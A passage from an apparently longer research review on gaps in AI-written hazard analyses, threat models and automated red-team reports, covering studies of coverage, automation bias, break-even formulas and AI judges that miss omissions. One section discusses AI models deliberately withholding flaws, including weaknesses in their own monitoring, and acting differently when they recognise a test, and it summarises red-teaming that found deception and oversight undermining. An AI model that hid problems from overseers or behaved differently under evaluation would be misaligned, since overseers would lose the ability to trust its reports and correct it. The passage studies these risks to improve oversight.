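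## How complete are AI-written hazard lists and red-team reports, and do they widen or narrow what people consider?

The more an incomplete list omits, the more harm it can do. Suppose a reviewer would find half of the omitted failure modes unaided, but only a quarter after reading the list. Total coverage would then fall by 1.25 percentage points if the list names 95 percent of all failure modes, and by 12.5 points if it names 50 percent.

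### Where failure modes drop out

A team gets a hazard analysis from a language model by describing the system, choosing a method or set of categories, and prompting the model for entries. The model or the team then removes duplicates and doubtful entries and ranks the rest. Teams build threat models, which cover deliberate attacks, in much the same way. They often start from a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves between the parts of a system, and use the STRIDE categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

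A failure mode can drop out of an AI-written hazard list at any of five steps. The system description may not mention the part that fails, the categories may have no place for the failure, the model may not generate it, a filter may mistake it for a fabrication and delete it, or it may rank so low that nobody reads it. If each step kept 90 percent of the failure modes that reached it, about 59 percent would remain at the end.

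In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) measured coverage on software whose flaws they knew. They gave diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately insecure practice applications to ThreMoLIA, a tool they had built on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool. One application, a mock bank, has 63 known vulnerabilities.

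| Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |
| Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |

The description made a large difference, though the fullest documentation did not produce the best single result. Assuming the merged result only combined the two earlier results, 48 vulnerabilities appeared in both, ten in only one, and five in neither. The categories also mattered. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best results covered all ten.

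The 92 percent is probably close to the most an overseer could expect. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if any entry described it or the condition that made it possible, so one broad entry could cover several. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may also have seen them in training, although Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce that risk. And people who build practice software plant well-known kinds of flaws, the kinds a language model is most likely to list.

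Comparisons with human analysts have been less favorable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. The tools' language models may have been weaker than GPT-5, but the standard was also different, because an expert can name threats specific to one system.

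Expert lists can also have gaps. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models' output lacked the depth of expert work but included plausible threats missing from the 745. A measured coverage of 80 percent therefore means 80 percent of the threats already recorded, which may not be all of them.

### The right hazard without its circumstances

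A list can also name a hazard but leave out what makes it dangerous. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers describe what could happen when part of a car malfunctions. They then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from class A up to class D.

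All 3,000 cases in the collection concern the same malfunction, a car producing drive force the driver didn't intend, in different traffic situations. Given three worked examples, the models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1 at identifying the people at risk. But the best score for matching the expert's account of how the accident would unfold in each situation was 0.20. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

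In examples of the errors, Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out road curvature, slippery surfaces, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic, though they do not report how often. In one case, the expert had described a car that unexpectedly accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 meters ahead. The model's version left out the slope and the distance, describing a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but not the slope, so the model may have left out the distance despite receiving it, and may never have received the slope.

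Every case named the malfunction in advance, so these results do not show how many failure modes the models would have left out. Missing details may also do less harm than missing entries, because readers can sometimes fill in the details themselves. Students in the fault-tree experiments could supply the causes under a branch from its name alone, and an engineer who reads about unintended acceleration might likewise think of it happening on a wet bend.

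The ratings are a more serious problem because they determine which entries get attention. The models sometimes rated a hazard that experts had put in class A, B or C as needing no safety class, which means ISO 26262 would require no special safety measures for it. They did this for 14.9 percent of such hazards when they answered directly, and for 41.0 percent when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first. These hazards are on the list, but an engineer who works through only the entries with a safety class would never consider them.

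Earlier models had trouble identifying the consequences of a threat. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to sort six known threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. Nearly all the answers classed eavesdropping on one internal connection only as information disclosure, although an eavesdropper may then impersonate someone or alter data. Newer models may well do better. The prompt also asked for categories without explanation, which gave the models little reason to consider what an attacker would do next.

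### Narrow instructions

Models can also omit problems that they are able to recognize. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and a separate sign of something dangerous, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When four models were asked for all clinically significant findings, they reported the dangerous sign almost every time. When they were given the same descriptions but asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous sign in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent.

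When Shin also told the models to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, none of them ever reported the sign, which shows little more than that they followed the instruction. The request for a work-up is more worrying because it did not forbid anything and resembles what a busy doctor might type. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios with more conspicuous hazards. One of the seven models in the wider study mostly kept reporting dangers outside its task. In a test of 24 scenarios, a second AI with an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding.

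Shin compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one task fail to notice something obvious. In an experiment Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. An overseer who asks an AI for the cybersecurity threats to an insulin pump, and reviews the answer with cybersecurity in mind, could narrow both the AI's search and their own in the same way. A colleague who receives only the finished list may not know how narrow the question was.

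### Automated red-team reports

Automated red-teaming can also miss problems, because anyone running a test can report a problem only if the model misbehaves during it. A prominent tool for this kind of testing is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025 and has used in the safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

As Anthropic describes the process, researchers write seed instructions, which are short descriptions of a situation or behavior they want to test. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan and holds a long conversation with the target model, using simulated tools. A judge model then scores each transcript on several dimensions, and the researchers search and filter the scores to find the transcripts most worth reading.

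If nobody wrote a seed for a kind of misbehavior, it will appear only by luck. Even with a suitable seed, the auditor may fail to provoke the behavior, perhaps because the target recognizes the test. For this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. The judge may also give a low score to a transcript that does contain misbehavior.

Anthropic ran the first version of Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse, among other problems. Version 2.0 added 70 scenarios, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for a later version, lists more than 170 built-in seeds. The developers describe their early evaluations as a broad pilot. The increase in seeds doesn't show what share of possible misbehavior the test covers.

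If each of the 111 seeds ran once on each of the 14 models, the result was 1,554 conversations, far more than most teams would read closely, so reviewers depend heavily on the judge's scores. Unlike readers of a hazard list, they can look for what the judge overlooked by reading some of the low-scoring conversations, since the misbehavior is still in the transcripts. They can't use this method to find misbehavior that never occurred in the tests.

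Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers of Petri's output find something the judge missed. In a study by Park and colleagues, students submitted nearly all their AI-drafted reports unchanged, which suggests that reviewers might not catch such omissions often.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Each gap described so far has an innocent explanation, but a model might also withhold a problem, such as a weakness in how it is monitored, because reporting it would work against one of the model's goals. Unlike accidental gaps, which are most likely where the AI lacks information or skill, strategic gaps could be anywhere, including where the AI is normally excellent.

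*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of such behavior and a way to test for it. The seven categories include deception, sabotage of research, and "influence operations", in which a model shapes the information that human decision-makers receive to suit its own objectives. AI agents used the taxonomy to generate 1,052 scenarios, each with one checklist for the model's answer and another for its written reasoning. The checklist items are labeled by the kind of behavior they indicate, such as omission or concealment.

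A model may fail to mention a harm strategically or by accident, and its answer alone doesn't show which. The checklist for reasoning could distinguish the two, because reasoning in which the model considers deceiving the user points to strategy. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so Kumarage and colleagues made the scenarios hard enough that a model would need to reason in writing. Earlier research had found that this makes the reasoning more faithful.

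The test covered eleven models with openly available weights. A scenario counted as a detection if the model met more than 30 percent of the weighted checklist. Detection rates ranged from 14 percent for GLM-5 to 73 percent for Qwen3-235B. For influence operations alone, they ranged from 18 to 85 percent. These rates combine omission with fabrication, manipulation and other signals, in scenarios designed to provoke them, so an overseer can't use the rates to estimate how often a model would deliberately leave a hazard off a list.

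Newer models generally had lower rates. GLM-5's predecessor, GLM-4.7, had a rate of 71 percent. Kumarage and colleagues consider two explanations. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may more often recognize a test and adjust their behavior. Detection was lowest, at 29 percent on average, in scenarios about whether a model notices it is being evaluated. This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

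Shin's method could help here, because it first establishes that a model can report a problem and then changes one thing, which in Shin's case was the instruction. An experimenter studying strategic omission could keep the instruction the same and change who benefits, for instance by asking a model to list the flaws in code it believes it wrote, and then in the same code under a stranger's name. If the model consistently listed fewer flaws when it believed the code was its own, lack of skill could not explain the difference.

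If an AI strategically left faults off its list, that would also undermine the argument that a missing entry is good evidence that a fault doesn't exist, because even an AI that detects most faults of that kind might withhold that one.

### Judging threats with an AI's advice

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, studied how AI advice affects people who must decide which threats on a list are real. In their pilot, 41 master's students considered two routine programming tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on the platform Kubernetes. For each task, they received five real threats and five bogus ones. One bogus threat was that an outsider without privileges could submit code to the repository, which GitHub's protection rules prevent.

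All students received a written description of the tasks. Some also received a data flow diagram, some could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo about each threat, and some had both. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Help beyond the description | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
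| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| AI | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and AI | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the AI accepted more real threats and more bogus ones. Similarly, marks on mammograms led radiologists to recall more women with cancer and more healthy women. Overall, students who had only the AI made about as many correct judgments as students with no help, and those with both the AI and the diagram did worst. Each group had about ten students, so chance could explain much of this. All the students who had the AI took its first piece of advice, and most of them were new to security or had attended only a few lectures.

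Mbaka and Tuma planned a larger experiment with practitioners. In *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a talk on this research, Mbaka (2025) summarises what appears to be the completed study under the title "Less is more". People with a diagram or an AI did no better than people with neither, and having both was no better than having one. The talk includes no figures, but these conclusions suggest that the AI's apparent help with real threats in the pilot did not amount to better judgment overall.

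Nobody in the pilot could discover an unlisted threat, because the task was to accept or reject the threats supplied. The results show another drawback of a long AI-written list. If people accept more of the bogus entries, they will spend time guarding against them instead of looking for threats the list omits.

### Lists that prompt ideas

Some tools use AI-written risks to start people thinking. Farsight (Wang et al., 2024) is for people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model. It shows them news reports of related AI incidents and AI-generated suggestions of how people might use the application, whom it could affect and what harm it could do. Users can edit these suggestions and add their own. In a study with 42 such builders, those who had used Farsight were afterwards better at naming a prompt's potential harms without help.

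That is evidence of widening, because the participants no longer had the suggestions in front of them. They may have learned which kinds of harm to look for, such as harm to people who never use the application. But the test measured what people carried over from the tool, while the detection ratio concerns what they overlook when they have a list in front of them. Someone could learn a lot from Farsight's suggestions about one application and still miss the harm those suggestions left out.

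The teams in Zhou and colleagues' study named more risks when they started from an AI-written list than when they started from one written by practitioners. Those teams, like Farsight's users, had to think of further risks, whereas the students in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot had to judge the risks they were given.

This difference in task could change the effect of the same list. One of the 79 possible failures on the physicist's list for the radiotherapy software is that staff skip their own quality check because they assume the software has done it. A physicist who is checking off the list asks whether the clinic has a safeguard against this, writes down the answer and moves to the next entry, finishing after entry 79. A physicist who is using the list for ideas has no set stopping point and might ask where else in the clinic two parties each assume that the other has checked, which can lead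 to a failure that is not on the list.

The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues fits this account, though it doesn't test it. The developers had to produce a full review, and starting from a complete list of the planted issues hardly changed how many further problems they raised. A direct test would give two groups the same incomplete list and amount of time, then ask one group to verify the entries and the other to add to them. It would compare how many unlisted items each group found with the number found by people who had no list.

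A list that prompts ideas can also narrow them. Kumarage and colleagues withheld earlier scenarios from their scenario generator because they expected existing examples to lead to minor variations on the same theme. A separate component checks each new scenario against the earlier ones for similar wording and for recurring plots, such as monitoring that happens to be offline, because two scenarios can look different and still test the same thing.

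People who brainstorm from one AI-written list may need a similar check. Yu and colleagues observed that security testers found more with an AI agent, but that their attack paths tended to converge. If every member of a team starts from the same list, each might name more risks while the team considers fewer kinds.

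## When would an incomplete list be worse than no list?

A risk list informs reviewers of the failure modes it names, but it may also make them miss others they would have found alone. An incomplete list is worse than no list when this harm outweighs the benefit. Siddique's paper on safety engineering expresses this comparison as a formula and uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI-written analysis narrows an engineer's reasoning.

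Siddique describes four ways a list can make an engineer less able to find the failure modes it omits. The AI's way of dividing up the system keeps some failure modes from occurring to the engineer (framing), checking the entries takes effort, the engineer doubts findings that the list doesn't confirm, and the engineer works to a shorter schedule. For each one, Siddique assumes what fraction of the engineer's ability to find unlisted items remains: 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for effort, 0.7 for doubt and 0.6 for time. The product of these values, the detection ratio, is about 0.10, so an engineer with the list would find unlisted items at about a tenth of their usual rate. Siddique states that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering.

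### The break-even point

Let q_AI be the share of failure modes that the AI's list names, q_h the share that the reviewer would find alone, and r the detection ratio. For a reviewer who accepts every correct entry, the coverage formula is then

coverage with the list = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × r × q_h

Without the list, coverage is q_h. The two are equal when q_AI × (1 − r × q_h) = q_h − r × q_h, which gives

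break-even q_AI = q_h × (1 − r) / (1 − r × q_h)

In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone would find 85 percent of the failure modes, and the AI's list names 65 percent. With the list, the engineer finds unlisted failure modes at only a tenth of the usual rate. Total coverage is then 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68 percent, which is 17 percentage points lower than without the list.

Siddique puts the break-even point for this example at 0.74, but the formula gives about 0.84. With a list that named 74 percent of the failure modes, this engineer would catch only 76 percent of them, compared with 85 percent without a list. A break-even point of 0.74 would require a detection ratio of about 0.5, five times the ratio in the example.

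The break-even point can't be higher than q_h, because a list that names as many failure modes as the reviewer would have found alone can't reduce the total, even if the reviewer stops searching after reading it. This holds only if the reviewer keeps every correct entry. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment deleted about 11 percent of GPT-4's points. If Siddique's engineer deleted that share of the correct entries, coverage would fall from 68 to 61 percent.

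### How much would the reviewer have found alone?

An unaided reviewer who finds 85 percent of the failure modes is very good. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had ten teams of master's students use the STRIDE categories to look for security threats to a newspaper publishing system. The teams found 36 percent of the threats on average. A year later, four more teams analysed a version with log-in and access controls and found 31 percent.

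For a team with a q_h of 0.36 and the same detection ratio of 0.10, the break-even point falls to 0.34. The list that lowered coverage for Siddique's engineer would raise this team's coverage from 36 to 66 percent.

Coverage varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. On the same assumptions, the 65 percent list would cut the first team's coverage from 96 to 68 percent and raise the second's from 13 to 65 percent. A manager could not rely on the teams' own judgment of their coverage, because their questionnaire answers suggested that they didn't realise how many threats they had missed.

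These figures are only a rough guide to professional work. The students also had STRIDE's catalogue of generic threats, and Scandariato and colleagues counted omissions against that catalogue. Their result therefore describes people working from a general checklist, not people working without a list.

### How low is the detection ratio?

Siddique's value of 0.10 depends heavily on treating what the engineer finds as proportional to search time. Suppose managers cut the schedule from 40 hours to 24 and the engineer spends 30 percent of that on open search. That leaves 7.2 hours, or 18 percent of the original time, so under the formula the engineer finds 18 percent as much. But people usually find the easier problems first, so the early hours should produce more than the late ones.

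Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on the time people spend checking AI drafts, uses a standard result from search theory:

share found after *t* hours = 1 − e^(−*t*/*κ*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a problem. If 40 hours are enough to find 85 percent of the failure modes, 7.2 hours are enough to find 29 percent, which is about a third as much. The detection ratio then rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and coverage in Siddique's example from 68 to 71 percent. The list is still harmful, but slightly less so. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team worked and the number of correct threats it reported, which also counts against a proportional loss, although ten teams are too few to rule one out.

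A measured ratio makes more difference. The ratio in mammography was about 0.55 in the study by Taib and colleagues and around 0.9 in the earlier British trial. The table shows what these ratios would mean for a reviewer who finds 85 percent of the risks when working alone.

| Detection ratio | Break-even point | Coverage with a 65% list | Coverage with a 95% list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (Siddique's assumptions) | 84% | 68% | 95.4% |
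| 0.55 (lower mammography figure) | 72% | 81% | 97.3% |
| 0.90 (higher mammography figure) | 36% | 92% | 98.8% |
| 1 (no effect on search) | 0% | 95% | 99.3% |

At a ratio of 0.55, the 65 percent list does slight harm, and at 0.90 it is clearly useful. It switches from harmful to helpful at about 0.67, so the evidence from mammography doesn't settle whether such a list would help this reviewer. Siddique writes that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but the claim that the list does harm is false for some of the range that researchers have measured.

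The ratio for risk lists could also fall outside that range, because an unmarked tumour still appears on the mammogram, whereas overseers have to think of an unlisted hazard themselves. The mammography studies also did not test a shortened schedule. If the cut from 40 hours to 24 further reduced a ratio of 0.55, the ratio would fall to 0.44, assuming diminishing returns to review time, and coverage would be 78 percent.

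According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In an experiment it cites, 2,784 people worked on labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Adding a hazard to a formal analysis takes considerable effort, because the engineer has to describe it, score it and perhaps defend it to colleagues.

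If the pattern Povyakalo and colleagues saw among mammogram readers also holds for risk lists, the best reviewers would have the lowest detection ratios as well as the most detections to lose.

### When people and AI miss the same things

The formula assumes that unlisted failure modes are no harder for people to find than listed ones. The mammography results suggest otherwise, since the cancers the software missed were also harder for Alberdi and colleagues' unaided readers to find.

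Suppose Siddique's engineer, working alone, would find 95 percent of the listed failure modes and 66 percent of the others, still 85 percent overall. With a detection ratio of 0.55, coverage with the list is then 78 percent instead of 81. The list helps less because it mostly names problems the engineer would have found anyway.

For the same reason, a more complete list may not be much more useful. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) considered a hypothetical mammography system in which a reader using software missed 18.9 percent of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases by 90 percent lowered that figure only to 18.7 percent, because readers rarely needed help with those cases. The same improvement on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1 percent, although only a tenth of the cases were difficult. Similarly,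 a developer could make a risk list more complete by adding obvious hazards without helping a good reviewer much.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between a person's evidence and an AI's can cause harm even if nobody searches less. In the model, a person combines their own information with an AI's recommendation as if the two were independent, and so counts the shared evidence twice. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, an AI makes decisions worse unless it is capable enough to outweigh the double-counting. With a lot of overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the assisted person.

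Amin and colleagues model a recommendation rather than a list, but a list can lead to the same mistake. If an engineer and a language model have both learned from the same safety standards, they may both miss a hazard those standards omit. If the engineer treats the language model's list as a second opinion, the hazard's absence from it will seem to confirm that the hazard doesn't exist.

### When the list is nearly complete

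A list that names 95 percent of the failure modes is better than none at every ratio in the table, so it is more useful to compare what the reviewer adds to the list with what they could have added. Out of 100 failure modes, the list omits five. A reviewer whose search wasn't affected by the list would miss an average of 0.75 of those five. With a detection ratio of 0.10, the reviewer would miss 4.6. Total coverage is high in both cases, but the second reviewer misses six times as many failure modes and adds almost nothing to what the AI found.

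The ratio could also fall as lists improve. Strigini and colleagues warned that readers might become less attentive as software became more dependable. In Lijo's model, this can be sensible. In one example, an undetected mistake wastes ten hours, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, and repairing it takes ten minutes. The best policy is to check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10 percent of drafts contain a mistake, and for less than one minute if 1 percent do. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a mistake, so a better AI saves time without improving the finished work.

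This model concerns mistakes in a draft, but a reviewer who knows that a list omits very little has the same reason to search less. The danger is that they overestimate how complete the list is. Lijo tested the effect of overestimation on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment had no human reviewers, and people might reduce their checking less.

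### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique mainly recommends changing who works first and what each side sees. The paper compares four arrangements, again with an engineer who finds 85 percent alone and an AI that finds 65 percent.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Mechanisms that remain | Siddique's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes the analysis and the engineer reviews it | All four | 68% |
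| Independent analysis | Engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their findings | A shortened schedule, in a milder form | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | The engineer finds the hazards and the AI does supporting work, such as formatting | None, unless supporting work affects the analysis | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | The engineer finishes an analysis, then asks the AI for gaps | Doubt during revision, and a shortened schedule | 90% |

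Independent analysis removes framing, verification effort and doubt because the engineers have no AI output to read while they work. However, its 88 percent is for three engineers, while the 68 percent for serial dependency is for one. With one engineer each, independent analysis reaches 84 percent and serial dependency 68 percent. With three, they reach 88 and 73 percent. Independent analysis keeps most of its advantage, but with one engineer it falls just below the 85 percent that the engineer finds without AI.

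That last result can't be right if the engineer has the same amount of time, because combining two sets of findings can't remove any. Siddique's formula subtracts 12 percentage points for blind spots that everyone shares, but the engineer's 85 percent already excludes them. The combined coverage would be 95 percent if the engineer's and the AI's omissions were unrelated, and 85 percent if the AI found nothing that the engineer had missed.

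The true figure within that range depends on how often both miss the same failure mode. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI systems build and test, therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of checkers rather than of either one, and adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. But checkers who work separately may still miss the same things. In tests on forecasting questions in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), current models' errors did not naturally differ from people's in the way needed for the two together to outperform either alone.

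Tool augmentation avoids the problem by keeping the AI out of the search for hazards, but it also gives up whatever the AI would have found. Its weakness is that some tasks that look like support can still affect the analysis, as when an engineer asks an AI to summarise accident reports and the summary omits a cause. Siddique gets 84 percent by assuming that such errors are rare. If they were five times as common, the formula would give 79 percent.

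Human-initiated exploration has the highest figure because the engineer finishes their own analysis before the AI can influence it. The AI may then follow the engineer's way of dividing up the system, and the engineer may reject some of its suggestions, but neither can reduce what the engineer has already found. Siddique notes that a shortened schedule would still affect the engineer's first analysis, but the formula leaves this out. If cutting 40 hours to 24 reduced the engineer's own coverage in proportion, from 85 to 51 percent, the final figure would be 67 percent, slightly below the 71 percent for serial dependency. If later hours add less coverage than earlier ones, the final figure would be 78 percent. The benefit of working first therefore depends partly on whether managers leave enough time for it. Experiments that vary the order of work can test that benefit better than the formula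 can.

Siddique advises choosing an arrangement for each activity rather than for a whole project. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* shows how one project can mix them. The researchers used a language model to help parse a document describing how the system would operate, which is close to tool augmentation. They also reviewed loss scenarios drafted by a model, which is serial dependency. A finished hazard table doesn't show which arrangement produced it, so Siddique wants independent safety assessors to ask how the team did each part of the work.

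## Can a second AI find what the first one left out?

An overseer who doubts that an AI-written list is complete could give it to another AI and ask what is missing. This is much cheaper than a second human analysis, but language models tend to be better at spotting wrong entries than missing ones, because a missing entry gives the model no text to check against the evidence.

### Gaps in a text

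In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. They gave 14 language models the original and shortened versions of each text and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using F1, a measure that falls when a model overlooks missing lines or names lines that are still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71, and no model scored above 40 on code changes. The researchers also tested three of the models on texts with stray lines inserted instead of lines removed. On poems, these three scored about 99 at finding inserted lines, compared with between 30 and 74 at finding missing ones. They scored at least 86 at finding inserted lines in code changes.

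Language models process text through attention, a mechanism that relates each piece of the text to the others. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to find omissions because a gap contains nothing for attention to relate to the rest. Consistent with this, scores rose by an average of 36 percent when a marker showed where each missing line had been. Markers can't help an overseer, though, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

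These models date from early 2025, and several generations have followed, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. An AI agent could also solve this task by running an ordinary file-comparison program. A risk list is harder to check because there is no complete original to compare it with.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.1, review short lists. For each review, the model received 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfy the rule. Some lists included two wrong words, some lacked two correct ones, and some were already right. GPT-5.1 caught 94 percent of the wrong words and restored 64 percent of the missing ones, but it also added words to 54 percent of the lists that were already right.

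Chen and colleagues subtract the last figure from the one before it and conclude that they can't tell whether the model detects omissions or just tends to add words. That conclusion is a little harsh, because restoring the exact missing word is harder than adding any word. But the tendency is still a problem for overseers, because if a model usually names something when asked what is missing, its answer is weak evidence that the first list was incomplete.

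On the related task of writing such lists itself, GPT-5.1's F1 score rose from 67 to 98 when it could reason before answering, probably because it could apply the rule to one word at a time. An overseer has no comparable rule for identifying the hazards of an elder-care robot.

### Missing facts in medical notes

Medical notes are closer to risk lists, because they summarise a complicated situation in free text and an omission can hurt someone. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Companies often check the drafts with a second language model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

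Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. They built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with a sound note and a copy with one fault, and used 495 pairs in the main evaluation. In 293 of these, the faulty copy lacked the main statement of a fact from the consultation, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202, it contained an added or altered statement.

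The researchers compared eight judge designs that differed in three ways. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note was complete. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times, with the eight answers averaged. The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the faulty note below the sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

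In practice, a judge sees only one note, without a complete version to compare it with. The two yes-or-no designs that checked for completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the complete notes. The best scoring design flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fox and colleagues then tried the usual remedies:

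- **Rewording.** One judge's instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13 to 26 percent, but the judge still flagged 12 percent of complete notes.
- **Voting.** Asking eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination on omissions by less than 0.04 on average.
- **Prompt optimisation.** A program rewrote the instructions repeatedly and kept the versions that scored better. The improvements disappeared on consultations that the program had not used.

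The eight designs ran without step-by-step reasoning to keep costs down. In a smaller test, reasoning raised one design's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, so part of the weakness came from leaving reasoning off. But reasoning also improved detection of added or altered content, and omissions remained harder to detect.

### One question per fact

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with many specific ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

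1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how much it would matter if the note lacked them.
3. The judge checks whether each fact appears in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of the complete notes. The other working method does much the same in a single prompt, written by the optimisation program, which tells the judge to list the facts first and then check each one. The judge couldn't follow these instructions until it was allowed to reason at length. It then flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. This method costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline,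 but it gives only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. In the smaller test, an ordinary judge that gave one overall score improved from 0.57 to 0.63 when it received the list of facts. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised the score to 0.79. How the system combined the verdicts also mattered, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. At a false alarm rate of 2.1 percent, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6 percent of the notes with an omission, while flagging any note that was missing a critical fact caught 20.6 percent.

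Both methods nearly always missed the omission when the note mentioned the fact in another section. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A careful reader might still find the fact in those notes, so these are the least serious omissions. In a risk list, a broad entry such as "human error" could mislead a judge in the same way.

Fox and colleagues also ran the methods, unadjusted, on notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of AI models had found omissions in 87 of these notes and no fault in another 174.

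| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Complete test notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes without a known fault flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods caught more on the real notes but also raised far more apparent false alarms. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because the real notes were missing more facts than the test notes, and the panel may have overlooked some of these omissions. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2 percent of the real notes with an omission and 5.2 percent of those without a known fault. A company would therefore need to set the threshold using its own notes.

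The pipeline's advantage also depends on the judge model. In the smaller test with a Gemini model, the pipeline flagged 22 percent of the notes with an omission and an ordinary judge flagged 17 percent. Each had a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline and sell evaluation tools, but they have released the test notes, instructions and verdicts so others can check the results.

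### What physicians catch

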